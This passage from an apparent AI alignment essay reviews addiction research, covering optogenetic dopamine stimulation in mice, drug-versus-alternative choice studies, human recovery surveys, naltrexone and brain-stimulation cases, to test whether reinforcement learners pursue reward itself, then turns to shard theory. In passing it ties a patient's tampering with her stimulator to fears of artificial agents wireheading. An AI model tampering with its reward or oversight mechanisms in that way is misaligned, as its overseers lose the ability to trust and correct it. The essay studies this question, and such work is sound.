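Cocaine doesn't act on dopamine alone, so even a rat that meets all three criteria can't show what dopamine does by itself. Christian Lüscher's group in Geneva avoided this problem with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) gave mice a light-sensitive protein in the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area and implanted an optical fibre above them. When a mouse pressed a lever, a light flashed, and five seconds later a laser made the cells fire in bursts for about fifteen seconds.

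All the mice learned to press the lever, and within days they reached the limit of 80 stimulations in less than an hour. An injection of cocaine just before a session cut the number of stimulations by well over half, which suggests that the drug and the laser work through the same circuits. Thirty days after their last session, mice put back in the box pressed the lever vigorously for the flashing light alone.

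The experimenters then ran four more sessions with a shock added to every third reward, both for mice that pressed for cocaine and for mice that pressed for sugar solution. They counted a mouse as resistant if it took at least 80 per cent as many rewards as before, and as sensitive if it cut its intake by more than 80 per cent.

| Reward | Mice | Resistant to shock | Sensitive to shock | In between |
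|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser stimulation of dopamine cells | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar solution | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The zero for sugar is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had adjusted the shock until it stopped mice pressing for sugar, and these mice were not hungry. The contrast between the laser and cocaine is more informative. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine cells directly may be much more addictive than any drug. The share of mice that persist is not fixed at 68 per cent, since Lüscher and his co-authors put it at about half in their 2020 review.

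Before the shocks began, the resistant mice had not pressed more than the sensitive mice or worked harder for a stimulation. In a separate group, resistant and sensitive mice were equally quick to pull their tails out of hot water. The only early sign was that resistant mice were more impatient, making more useless presses by the end of training in the five seconds between earning the stimulation and getting it.

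The difference seems to lie partly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes involved in decisions. Its cells were more excitable in resistant mice. When the experimenters used a drug to make these cells less active, only 5 of 16 mice persisted through the shocks, but 14 of the same 16 did in a later round without it. In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Pascoli and his colleagues traced the effect to the connections from this region to the dorsal striatum, which were stronger in mice that persisted. Strengthening these connections in mice that had stopped made them press again despite the shocks, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. NCCR Synapsy, a Swiss research network, notes that all these mice were genetically identical.

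This is good evidence that the dopamine signal alone doesn't determine whether a mouse becomes compulsive. Some mice became compulsive and others didn't, despite having the same genes, training and laser stimulation, and the experimenters could switch mice from one group to the other by changing a connection outside the dopamine cells.

### Sweet water, fat and company

The animals in these experiments could press a lever for one reward or go without it. Serge Ahmed's group at Bordeaux gave rats a choice between two rewards. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007), one lever delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and another let the rats drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, for 20 seconds. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, giving up one reward each time they took the other.

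By the second day, the rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, and 94 per cent of them did so overall. They preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst alone doesn't explain this. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the dose that would cause convulsions, did not change the preference for saccharin. Requiring more presses for each reward strengthened that preference, and delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened it only slightly.

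Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 earlier studies and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sweet water does. If the size of the dopamine rise determined choice, the rats should have picked cocaine. The researchers suggest that the brain may limit its response to such a large rise, or that sweetness acts strongly on the brain's own opioids. They also considered that cocaine may frighten rats as well as reward them, but thought this unlikely because rats used to the drug no longer hesitated to take it.

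Lenoir and colleagues also tested 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days and had more than tripled their intake. None preferred cocaine after ten days of choices. They describe such rats as addicted, but 18 days is far short of the three months over which addiction-like behaviour emerged in the 2004 study. Even if a fifth of rats were prone to addiction and showed it that early, a group of 11 would include no such rats about one time in twelve. The experiment shows that heavy use doesn't make cocaine irresistible to the ordinary rat, but it is much weaker evidence about the vulnerable minority.

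The Geneva group has since offered mice a choice between the laser and a drop of fat solution (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026, *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*). At first the stimulation lasted only two bursts. Of 68 mice, about 40 per cent preferred the fat, 41 per cent had no clear preference, and 19 per cent preferred the laser. The experimenters then lengthened the stimulation to 30 bursts for 27 of the mice. Six kept choosing fat, 14 switched towards the laser, and 7 preferred the laser at either length.

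The laser released similar amounts of dopamine in mice with different preferences. The mice differed in how much dopamine they released when they saw the cue for each reward, and this predicted which reward they chose. Once fat became predictable, its delivery no longer triggered a dopamine response, but the laser still did, as Redish had supposed drugs would. This persistent signal did not give all the mice the same preference.

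The company of another rat is an even better alternative to drugs than saccharin. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. The rats chose company over the drug almost every time. This held for both sexes, at different doses, and for rats that had scored high on the criteria for addiction-like behaviour. Rats chose the drug more often if the company was delayed or if choosing it brought a shock. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 cocaine study by Venniro's group with the same pattern.

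The result depends on the drug and the alternative. Rats preferred alcohol to company in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*. In *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, rats as a group chose heroin and food about equally, though 11 clearly preferred heroin and 6 clearly preferred food. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that monkeys tend to choose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even as they lose a lot of weight.

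### How many people become addicted, and how many stop

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people who try a drug become dependent on it. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) estimated from a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 that 23 per cent of those who had ever tried heroin had at some time become dependent on it, a little below the 25 to 40 per cent that Robinson and Berridge give. At the time, psychiatrists diagnosed dependence from signs such as tolerance, withdrawal, failed attempts to quit and continued use despite harm. Two papers by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later, larger survey to estimate the chances of becoming dependent and of recovering.

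| Drug | Users who had become dependent (1994) | Estimated lifetime chance of dependence among users (2011) | Time for half of dependent people to recover | Estimated lifetime chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% | 26 years | 84% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% | 14 years | 91% |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% | 5 years | 99% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% | 6 years | 97% |

For every drug but tobacco, most users never become dependent, and most of those who do eventually recover, many without treatment. Dawson and colleagues (2005) studied Americans who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. Three quarters were no longer dependent, but only about a quarter of the whole group had ever been treated.

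Household surveys make recovery look easier than it is. They miss people who have died and most who are homeless or in prison, and they count as recovered anyone who has stopped meeting the criteria for a while, including people who will relapse. Hser and colleagues (2001) found worse outcomes in severe addiction. They followed 581 men whom California had sent to compulsory treatment for heroin addiction in the early 1960s. After 33 years, 284 had died, and about a fifth of the 242 men interviewed tested positive for heroin.

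The best-known large-scale recovery from addiction was among American soldiers who served in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to get. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had come home in September 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had been addicted. The army tested men's urine before they left and kept back those who tested positive until they were off the drug. About 5 per cent of the men who had been addicted became addicted again in their first year at home, and about 12 per cent did within three years, usually briefly.

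About half of the men who had been addicted used narcotics again after coming home, and most of these did not become addicted again. So being unable to get heroin in the United States, or being away from everything that reminded them of it, doesn't fully explain why they recovered. Their recovery is also hard to reconcile with the idea that heroin permanently controls a person's motives. Still, a tour of duty lasted about a year, so few of the men had been addicted for long, and most had smoked heroin rather than injecting it. They also came home to families and jobs, which people who become addicted at home may already have lost.

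### Addiction as a disorder of choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman draws on facts like these in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) to argue that drug use in addicted people remains voluntary, meaning that it responds to benefits, drawbacks and other people's opinions. People tend to quit in their twenties and thirties, as work and children give them more to lose by using drugs. He then has to explain why someone would voluntarily do something that leaves them worse off.

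His answer is that people can compare either their options as they stand now or whole ways of living. Suppose that after ten days without the drug, a sober day is worth 8 and a drug day 10, and that each drug day in the past ten lowers the worth of both by 0.6. The drug is better by 10 to 8 on the first day, and still better, by 4 to 2, after ten drug days in a row. Someone who compares only today's options will take the drug every day and end up with days worth 4, although staying sober would give them days worth 8. To get back to 8, they first have to put up with a sober day worth 2 and several more poor days.

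This trap does not require a fault in the learning signal. Each day's value is accurate, but the person ignores how today's choice affects later days. The trap also explains why a good alternative helps, since anything that adds more than 2 to a sober day makes sobriety the better choice even today. In an experiment with 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence, Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave half vouchers for drug-free urine samples. Over 24 weeks, the voucher group stayed off cocaine for an average of nearly 12 weeks in a row, compared with 6 for the others.

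Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, also objects to treating drug use as something that merely happens to people, but she offers no single mechanism. A Publishers Weekly review quotes her as holding that there is no "one-size-fits-all explanation or theory of addiction". She argues that addiction is neither a brain disease nor a moral failing. Her title alludes to a caged rat that presses for cocaine until it dies, and it prompts the reader to ask what else the rat had to do. A person might use drugs because they lack decent alternatives, because they are in pain, or because they have built an identity around the drug.

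### What the laboratory alternatives leave out

Defenders of the compulsion theory can reply that laboratory choices are much easier than the choices of a severely addicted person. A rat that presses a lever a few times is certain to get sweet water within seconds. For a person quitting heroin, rewards such as a steady job or their children's trust may take months to arrive, or may never come. Venniro's own results support this reply, since rats chose the drug more often when access to another rat was delayed or came with a shock. *Friend of the Devil*, a 2022 review, starts from the view that drugs outcompete natural rewards in late addiction, and treats this as a central feature of addiction in humans.

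The benefit of an alternative can also end when the alternative is removed. According to *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder*, rats that give up methamphetamine because they can choose tasty food seek the drug more after 21 days of abstinence than after one day, once the food is no longer available. In the 2018 study, by contrast, choosing company prevented this increase in craving.

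Averages may hide the rats most relevant to addiction. Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013), in *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats*, found that the rats that chose cocaine over tasty food also showed other addiction-like behaviour. If that is right, the 6 per cent of rats that did not prefer saccharin are the ones to study. But Venniro's addiction-like rats chose the company of another rat about as readily as the rest did, so even a vulnerable animal's preference for a drug seems to depend on the alternatives.

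Heyman and his critics are partly describing different people. National surveys include many people who drank or used cocaine heavily in their twenties and then stopped, while clinics and courts see those who didn't. Severely addicted people sometimes respond to vouchers, so they have not lost all control, but quitting may still be harder for them than for a student who drinks too much.

### How much the learning signal explains

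The laser experiments are the best support yet for the premise that drugs cause addiction by acting on the brain's reinforcement signal. They remove every other action of a drug and still produce animals that relapse and persist despite shocks. But between a third and a half of the mice stopped, and a single connection from the cortex determined which ones. Acting on the signal can therefore be enough to produce compulsive drug-taking, but often isn't, so the premise is true only in something like the sense that smoking causes lung cancer.

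The evidence on Turner's claim about defaults is mixed. Most rats offered a choice between cocaine and a better alternative took the alternative, and most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted to it. This fits his view that direct access to the signal need not take over a learner that has other things to care about. But stronger and more direct stimulation led more animals to persist in seeking it or to prefer it to the alternative. About a quarter of the mice persisted for cocaine and about two thirds for the laser. Only a minority preferred short laser bursts to fat, but when the bursts were lengthened, 21 of 27 mice either already preferred the laser or moved towards preferring it. The mice were well fed and the fat was only a drop, so a better alternative might have drawn more of them away from the laser. Even so, the rates of addiction among human drug users don't put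 an upper limit on what a stronger signal could do.

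## Whether addicted people pursue the drug, the feeling or the signal

The third premise of the objection from addiction is that addicted people pursue reward itself. They might be pursuing any of at least four things: the act of taking the drug, the feeling it produces, relief from distress, or the reward signal in the brain. Persistent heroin use, even when it ends a marriage, doesn't show which one a person is after, because ordinary drug use delivers all four together. The useful evidence therefore comes from unusual cases in which a person or an animal can have one without the rest.

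Turner's test compares reward without the task to the task without reward. To apply it, we have to decide which of the four targets counts as the reward. The table shows what we would expect a person pursuing each target to accept and refuse.

| If the person is after | They should accept | They should turn down |
|---|---|---|
| The act of taking the drug | A cigarette without nicotine, or a syringe of salt water | The drug in a form that skips the ritual |
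| The drug's felt effect | Anything that feels the same, including an electrode | The drug, once something blocks the feeling |
| Relief from distress | Any treatment that ends the distress, even without a high | A high that leaves the distress in place |
| The reward signal as such | A dose too small to feel, if it still raises the signal | The drug, once it no longer raises the signal |

Most drug users probably want more than one of these, in proportions that vary with the drug and the person.

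### Taking the drug without its effect

The medicine naltrexone occupies the receptors that heroin acts on but does not activate them. Someone who injects heroin while on naltrexone still has the needle, the routine and the drug in their blood, but feels little or no high. Naltrexone also blocks the main way heroin raises dopamine. A person who wanted the act of injecting, or heroin as a substance, would keep injecting it anyway.

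People mostly don't keep using opioids when naltrexone blocks the effects. In a hospital experiment that Nancy Mello and colleagues published in 1981, heroin users on naltrexone took only a small fraction of the heroin on offer, while those on a placebo took most of it. In a 2011 trial, Evgeny Krupitsky and colleagues gave 250 recently detoxified patients in Russia a monthly injection of either naltrexone or a placebo. Over 24 weeks, the typical patient on naltrexone was free of opioids in 90 per cent of the weeks, compared with 35 per cent for the typical patient on placebo. Craving fell in the naltrexone group but not in the placebo group.

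So the act can't be the main target for most heroin users. But naltrexone takes away both the feeling and the signal, so these results can't show which of the two the patients were pursuing.

Cigarettes are different. Jed Rose and colleagues (2010) let smokers choose between puffs of smoke containing almost no nicotine and infusions of nicotine into a vein, and the smokers took more of the puffs. This is close to Turner's test, because the infusions acted on the brain without any smoking, while the puffs had hardly any of that effect. But nicotine is a weak reinforcer, and smokers have felt smoke in the throat just before nicotine reached the brain many thousands of times, so the puffs may have attracted them as a cue. I would not expect similar cues to make a heroin user choose salt water over heroin.

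Naltrexone also shows how people treat their own access to reward. Many patients skip the tablets, which restores heroin's effect. Those who skip them in order to feel heroin again are protecting their access to reward, as expected of a reward optimizer. But patients who ask for the monthly injection give up that access for weeks, knowing from experience what they will miss. Turner predicted that an agent with other values would leave the reward button alone, and these patients go further by disabling a button they have pressed many times.

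### Changing from one drug to another

In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, made the tablets hard to crush for snorting or injecting. Theodore Cicero and colleagues (2012) interviewed 103 people who had misused the drug, and about two thirds said they had moved to another opioid, most often heroin. Those who switched were evidently after something heroin could also supply, rather than one particular chemical or a tablet.

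That leaves the feeling, the relief and the signal, since one opioid can provide all three in place of another. Methadone, a long-acting opioid, helps separate them because it prevents withdrawal but gives little high to someone used to opioids. Many heroin users take it every day for years and use much less heroin, so relief must be a large part of what they wanted. Others use heroin on top of it, presumably for the feeling.

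If heroin users wanted the dopamine signal regardless of its source, cocaine should satisfy them at least as well as methadone, because it raises dopamine more directly. But cocaine does not treat heroin addiction. However, more than half of opioid users who seek treatment also use stimulants regularly, according to *Impact of Morphine Dependence and Withdrawal* (Seaman and Collins, 2021). This could mean that they want anything that raises dopamine, but it could equally mean that they get something different from each drug, such as calm from opioids and energy from stimulants.

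### Working for morphine that people could not feel

The volunteers who worked for morphine without noticing its effects come closest to pursuing the signal alone. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) studied five people who had injected heroin in the past. Each injection into a muscle took 3,000 lever presses, with a brief flash of light after every 100. The volunteers could earn one injection each weekday, and the dose stayed the same all week.

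The five participants in the study by Lamb and colleagues did not keep working for a placebo. Four of them kept working for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, and all five did for 7.5, 15 and 30 milligrams. On questionnaires about liking the drug and recognizing it, they answered no differently for the lowest dose than for the placebo. Their answers for the middle doses were inconsistent, and they said they liked the drug and identified it as "dope" only at the highest dose. Lamb and colleagues concluded that what makes people work for opioids can be separate from what they feel.

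The experiment had only five participants and relied on questionnaires, so it could have missed a slight easing of discomfort, and relief remains a possible target. If the participants really felt nothing, the drug's felt effect can't be what kept them pressing, but that wouldn't show they were aiming at the signal. Someone who wanted the signal itself would press just as hard after learning that the injection would never produce any feeling. Most people would probably ask for a bigger dose instead, but the experiment did not test this.

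In another study, opioid users could divide their work between morphine and money. Each set of presses they completed earned them either a ninth of the available dose or a dollar. As the dose rose, they worked more for morphine and less for money. Doubling the pay made them work less for the smallest dose that had motivated them, but not for the largest.

### Rats that work for an electric current

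Stimulating the brain with an electrode avoids the question of what a drug does in the body. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, first reported that rats would work for current to the brain. Norgren (2015), a former student of Olds, describes the discovery as partly an accident in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds was new to brain surgery, and the electrode in his first rat ended up well forward of its intended place in the midbrain. He let the rat roam a table top and switched on the current now and then. When he did this in one corner, the rat kept returning there, and when he moved the stimulation to another spot, the rat came to prefer that spot instead. He and Peter Milner then tested rats that could press a bar for the current themselves.

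Rats seek stimulation in only some parts of the brain. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, they stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 sites and avoided stimulation at 11. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when current reached the lateral hypothalamus also pressed for the current at a high rate. Depriving rats of food often made them press much more. If a rat wanted the signal for its own sake, hunger shouldn't matter, unless it makes the same current produce a bigger signal, which it may.

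The experiment closest to Turner's test made rats choose between food and electrical stimulation of the brain. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy let rats press a lever for food for only an hour a day, then gave them a second lever that delivered the stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour on stimulation and ate so little that they were starving. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, further forward, kept eating. The hypothalamic rats chose reward that came without food over food they needed, so they meet Turner's definition about as well as an animal can.

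Other findings make it less clear that these rats were planning to get a signal. Rats often stop pressing soon after the current is cut off, and some need a free pulse before they will start again. An animal that remembered the current as the best thing available and planned to get it would not need the free pulse. But Olds found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, so some sought the current before they had it.

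### Electrodes in people

The evidence on human self-stimulation comes mostly from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that the research began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. Much of it was indefensible. A New York Review of Books review of a book on Heath recounts that two of his early patients died of brain abscesses after the implants and that others had seizures and infections. His team gave LSD and mescaline to patients with schizophrenia to study the resulting psychosis, and tested a supposed brainwashing drug on a prisoner. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) examines a self-stimulation experiment from 1963 on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The paper reporting that experiment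 never states that he consented or understood its purpose.

Heath's best-known subject was B-19, a 24-year-old gay man whom Heath tried to make heterosexual. B-19 had been arrested on a drug charge and was confined to a psychiatric ward, so any consent he gave is worth little. When given a button that stimulated his septal region, he pressed it 1,500 times in three hours. He reported goodwill, alertness and a compulsion to masturbate.

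Heath's results are tainted, and they are also weak evidence because he chose the patients, recorded their reports and had a theory of pleasure to defend. But one of his findings went against that theory. In his 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, he concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient reportedly pressed the button most for a site that made him feel he was about to recover a memory, and kept pressing to bring the memory into focus. If that account is right, he was pursuing the memory and using the current to reach it.

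*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a better documented case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay for sensation, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also caused erotic sensations, though not orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She kept going despite disturbances of her heart rhythm, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for limits on her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) reproduces the clinical description.

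She is the clearest human example of wireheading in this literature, and her tampering closely matches what researchers fear from an artificial agent. She gave up most of the rest of her life for a sensation she produced without a partner or anything else that normally brings it. But she evidently wanted an erotic feeling. The electrode was in a sensory relay, not in the dopamine pathway, and nothing in the report suggests that she wanted a learning signal.

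Direct access to the brain's reward system doesn't always have this effect. The New York Review of Books describes a young man in Germany whose doctors put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. At five volts he was so euphoric that he felt he was losing control. He asked for four, where he rated his happiness at ten out of ten, and his doctors set the device at three. A Dutch patient with electrodes in the same region developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which vanished whenever the batteries ran down. He had no control over the current, so we can't tell whether he would have overused it. But the stimulation made him love certain songs, as Turner would expect of someone whose reward system was active while he listened.

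### How much of the third premise survives

If reward means the dopamine signal, the cases don't support the premise that addicted people pursue reward, because nobody in them knowingly chose the signal when it came without a feeling, relief or the drug.

The premise that addicted people pursue reward is better supported if reward means a felt effect or relief. Portenoy's patient pursued a sensation, heroin users accept substitutes that feel similar or end withdrawal, and many give up heroin when they can't feel it. For such people, the drug is largely a means to feeling a certain way. Turner had already allowed for such people, so the premise can be true of them without contradicting him. It would contradict him if addicted people pursued the reward signal itself, but that is unproven.

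That conclusion depends on treating the signal and the feeling as different targets. Some critics think this distinction matters less than the fact that people predict how rewarding their options will be and choose accordingly.

### Planners and the experience machine

A neuroscientist who has studied dopamine argues, against Turner, that people do optimize for reward but do it badly. When a decision matters, people imagine the outcomes, estimate how good each would be, and roughly add up the estimates. They leave things out and give too much weight to whatever is most vivid, so their choices often don't look like reward-seeking. On this view, a more capable person or machine would make better estimates and pursue reward more strictly. The critic points to wealthy people with plenty of free time who say they love new experiences. These people, the critic argues, no longer care much which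 experiences they have, and so have come close to wanting reward in general.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a natural test of whether people optimize for reward. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You would not know you were in it. Someone who optimizes for reward should plug in, but most people say they wouldn't.

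The critic argues that people refuse because they picture the suffering of those they would leave behind, and this one vivid loss outweighs all the pleasures they only vaguely foresee. That may be true of many refusals. But if it were the whole explanation, people would accept once someone assured them that their families would be fine or could join them. Nozick thought they would still object, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

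Surveys suggest that people refuse to plug into an experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have, and not only because they value reality. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place in such a machine. Only about half chose to leave it, and few did if their real life was in a prison. The choice to leave for an unknown reality is still evidence against the idea that people are simply reward optimizers, to the extent that answers about an imaginary machine are evidence.

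*AI Alignment and Human Reward* suggests that if the brain also rewards people for things like curiosity, a life high in reward would include achievement and excellence. This could help the critic explain why a reward optimizer would turn down heroin, which offers little of either. It doesn't explain why one would turn down Nozick's machine, which would supply the experience of achievement.

The argument from planning to reward also has a gap, because an agent can plan without pursuing reward. *Reward Function Design* points out that a common kind of reinforcement learner plans using a learned estimate of value, not the reward itself. Training makes the estimate resemble the reward, but the two differ in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a person's ordinary life brings 6 units of reward a day and the experience machine would bring 10. A planner that pursues reward and predicts it correctly will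 plug in. A planner that instead scores each imagined scene with the values it has learned so far might give a score of 1 to a body in a tank with no friends around, and would then stay out.

The second planner refuses to enter the machine, but if it spent a week inside, the rewards would raise the learned value of being there, perhaps until it no longer wanted to leave. People who refuse Nozick's machine have never been inside one, whereas people addicted to heroin have tried the nearest thing many times. Addicted people are therefore a fairer test of the critic's view, but this also suggests that learning from experience traps them, not cleverness. If better planning led to stricter reward-seeking, we would expect the best planners to be the most prone to addiction, but none of the evidence on habits, stress and poor alternatives suggests that they are.

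### Manufactured reward as misleading evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, agrees with the critic that people optimize for a single thing, but denies that it is reward. He calls it basic value, a quantity that minds represent and try to obtain, and treats reward signals only as evidence about it. He compares them to signals from the retina, which we use to judge how far away an object is. A person who wants to know the distance to a tree doesn't care about the retinal signal for its own sake.

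On this view, reward produced by pressing a button carries no information about the world, just as a tree painted on a window is no evidence of a tree outside. A person who knows where the reward came from can discount it. Lorell makes a similar point about eating ant larvae. Someone who finds them disgusting might conclude that they don't value the dish. If they then learn that humans have an inborn aversion to ants in the mouth, the disgust becomes weaker evidence about their values.

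The view has a mathematical side that fits drugs well, although de Font-Reaulx's example is sugar. Suppose a learner corrects its estimate V after each experience, by the usual rule:

V ← V + α × (signal − V)

The learned value V settles around the true worth of the experience if the signal's errors are random and average zero, but at the true worth plus b if the signal is always too high by b. If a drug's true worth to a person is −1, because of the harm it does, and its signal is inflated by 3, the person ends up valuing it at 2. More experience will not correct the mistake because every new dose inflates the signal by the same amount.

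So an addicted person would be pursuing value while misled about where it lies, and the third premise would be false of everyone. Yet most addicted people know where the reward comes from. De Font-Reaulx's comparison with an optical illusion partly accounts for this, since two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them. A person can likewise know that cocaine is bad for them and still feel its pull. But someone who has measured the lines will not usually bet that one is longer, whereas the cocaine user still buys cocaine. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, and addiction may show that what people know often doesn't change the estimates they act on.

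The view is also hard to refute. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and doesn't require that anything in the world correspond to it. He imagines a man named Kurt who optimizes for holiness, and argues that one could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. By the same reasoning, one could say that a person who reflectively and contentedly took heroin for life was pursuing basic value, and say the same of someone who hated every dose.

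### Addiction as the failure of a proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) explains addiction without assuming that anybody is aiming at the signal. Its analogy is a French colonial campaign in Hanoi in 1902. Officials who wanted fewer rats paid first for dead rats and later for tails. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. The tails were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and paying for them made them a worse measure of it.

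In the brain, the goal is the person's wellbeing and dopamine is one of the proxies. Representations of possible actions compete for attention, time and credit assignment. Those accompanied by dopamine grow stronger, including drug-taking, whether or not they benefit the person. This can happen without any part of the process wanting dopamine. John and colleagues add that conscious self-control, laws and social pressure usually keep the proxy from drifting far from the goal, which may be why most people who try drugs don't become addicted.

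This account fits Turner's view because the reward signal causes harm by shaping what gets strengthened. Like the view that reward is evidence, it needs a standard by which the drug user has gone wrong. John and colleagues borrow one from behavioural economics, which distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their choices from the preferences they would endorse. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy reject that distinction in their theory of rational addiction, and if their theory were right, there would be no proxy failure to explain.

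The psychiatrist George Ainslie objected that the paper gave no way to tell a hijacked goal from an ordinary one. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), he argues that addictive and ordinary choices run on the same reward process and differ only in timing. An addictive preference is temporary, and one mechanism for this is hyperbolic discounting, under which the value of a reward is its size divided by one plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose the multiple is 1 per day, a night of cocaine is worth 40, and the benefit of staying off it is worth 100 but arrives three days later. Ten days beforehand, the cocaine is worth 40 ÷ 11, or about 3.6, and staying off is worth 100 ÷ 14, or about 7.1, so the person resolves to abstain. On the night itself, the cocaine is worth 40 and abstaining is worth 100 ÷ 4, or 25, so the person takes the cocaine. If people discounted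 by a constant percentage per day, their ranking of the two would not change as the night approached.

Ainslie's criterion fits the hard cases better than the other accounts do. Portenoy's patient begged for limits on her access to the device and then demanded it back. A heroin user may ask for a month of naltrexone and regret it within days. Turner's definition requires an agent that reliably chooses reward, but these people choose it only when it is near. At other times, some of them go to considerable trouble to keep it out of reach.

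## How shard theory explains addiction, and the objections

Ainslie's drug users choose reward when it is near and guard against it at other times, as if different motives controlled their choices in different situations. Turner and Pope's shard theory describes human values in a similar way. It holds that many learned influences shape a person's decisions. Reward formed all of these influences, but it is not what they aim at. The fourth premise of the objection from addiction is that, if Turner is right, reinforcement does not produce agents that pursue reward. Whether his theory implies this depends on what it allows an addicted person to want.

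### The baby and the juice pouch

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, uses the example of a baby who learns to want juice. The baby's genes supply a few simple reward circuits, one of which responds to the taste of sugar. Pope said on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, that genes specify little behaviour beyond things like a heartbeat, flinching from pain and looking at faces. He thinks a child learns most of what it knows through prediction. The brain keeps predicting what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, which builds up ideas of objects such as a juice pouch. CHAI lists this idea, which neuroscientists call predictive processing, alongside reinforcement learning as a starting point of shard theory.

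Suppose juice reaches the baby's mouth and the sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, such as reaching for the pouch, so the baby is more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees. Later it learns to work out where a pouch might be and go looking for it, because doing so also led to juice. The baby now has a juice-shard, which makes it try to get juice in situations like those where it has had juice before.

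The baby was thinking about the pouch when reward arrived. It doesn't know it has a reward circuit, so credit assignment had no thoughts about the circuit to strengthen. The baby therefore learned to value juice, not the signal that sugar sets off. If someone could trigger the circuit without juice, the juice-shard would give the baby no reason to want that.

One might ask why the baby couldn't still learn to act for the sake of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner answers a similar question about his trash robot by asking why anyone would single out reward. If the robot works in a blue room, it could equally learn to put trash away because doing so leads to blue walls, but nobody expects that.

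The comparison with blue walls works well for the reward signal, which the baby can't perceive, but less well for the taste, which it can. Sweetness comes with juice, fruit and cake, whereas thoughts about a pouch come only with juice, so every sweet food should strengthen a liking for sweetness. Turner sees a similar possibility for artificial agents. If an agent trains on many tasks, thoughts about reward may gain strength from all of them, while thoughts about one task gain strength only from that task. He replies that such training equally favours agents that simply do the rewarded tasks, so wanting reward is only one of the values it could produce. The juice story therefore makes it plausible that a child will want juice and sweet things in general, and much less plausible that it will want its own reward circuit to fire.

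### Cocaine as value drift

Turner applies the same account to cocaine, as an example of what he calls value drift: a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday situations. He prefers this real example to the imaginary pill, common in discussions of value change, that makes the taker enjoy killing. In his account, when someone snorts cocaine, the huge reward greatly strengthens the decision to take it. This creates an unusually strong cocaine-shard that is active in an unusually wide range of situations. Turner says that this simplifies a great deal.

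The rule that trained the litter robot shows how one large reward could have this effect. A reward of 10 instead of 1 would have raised the robot's chance of picking up litter next time to more than 99.9 per cent, rather than about 73 per cent.

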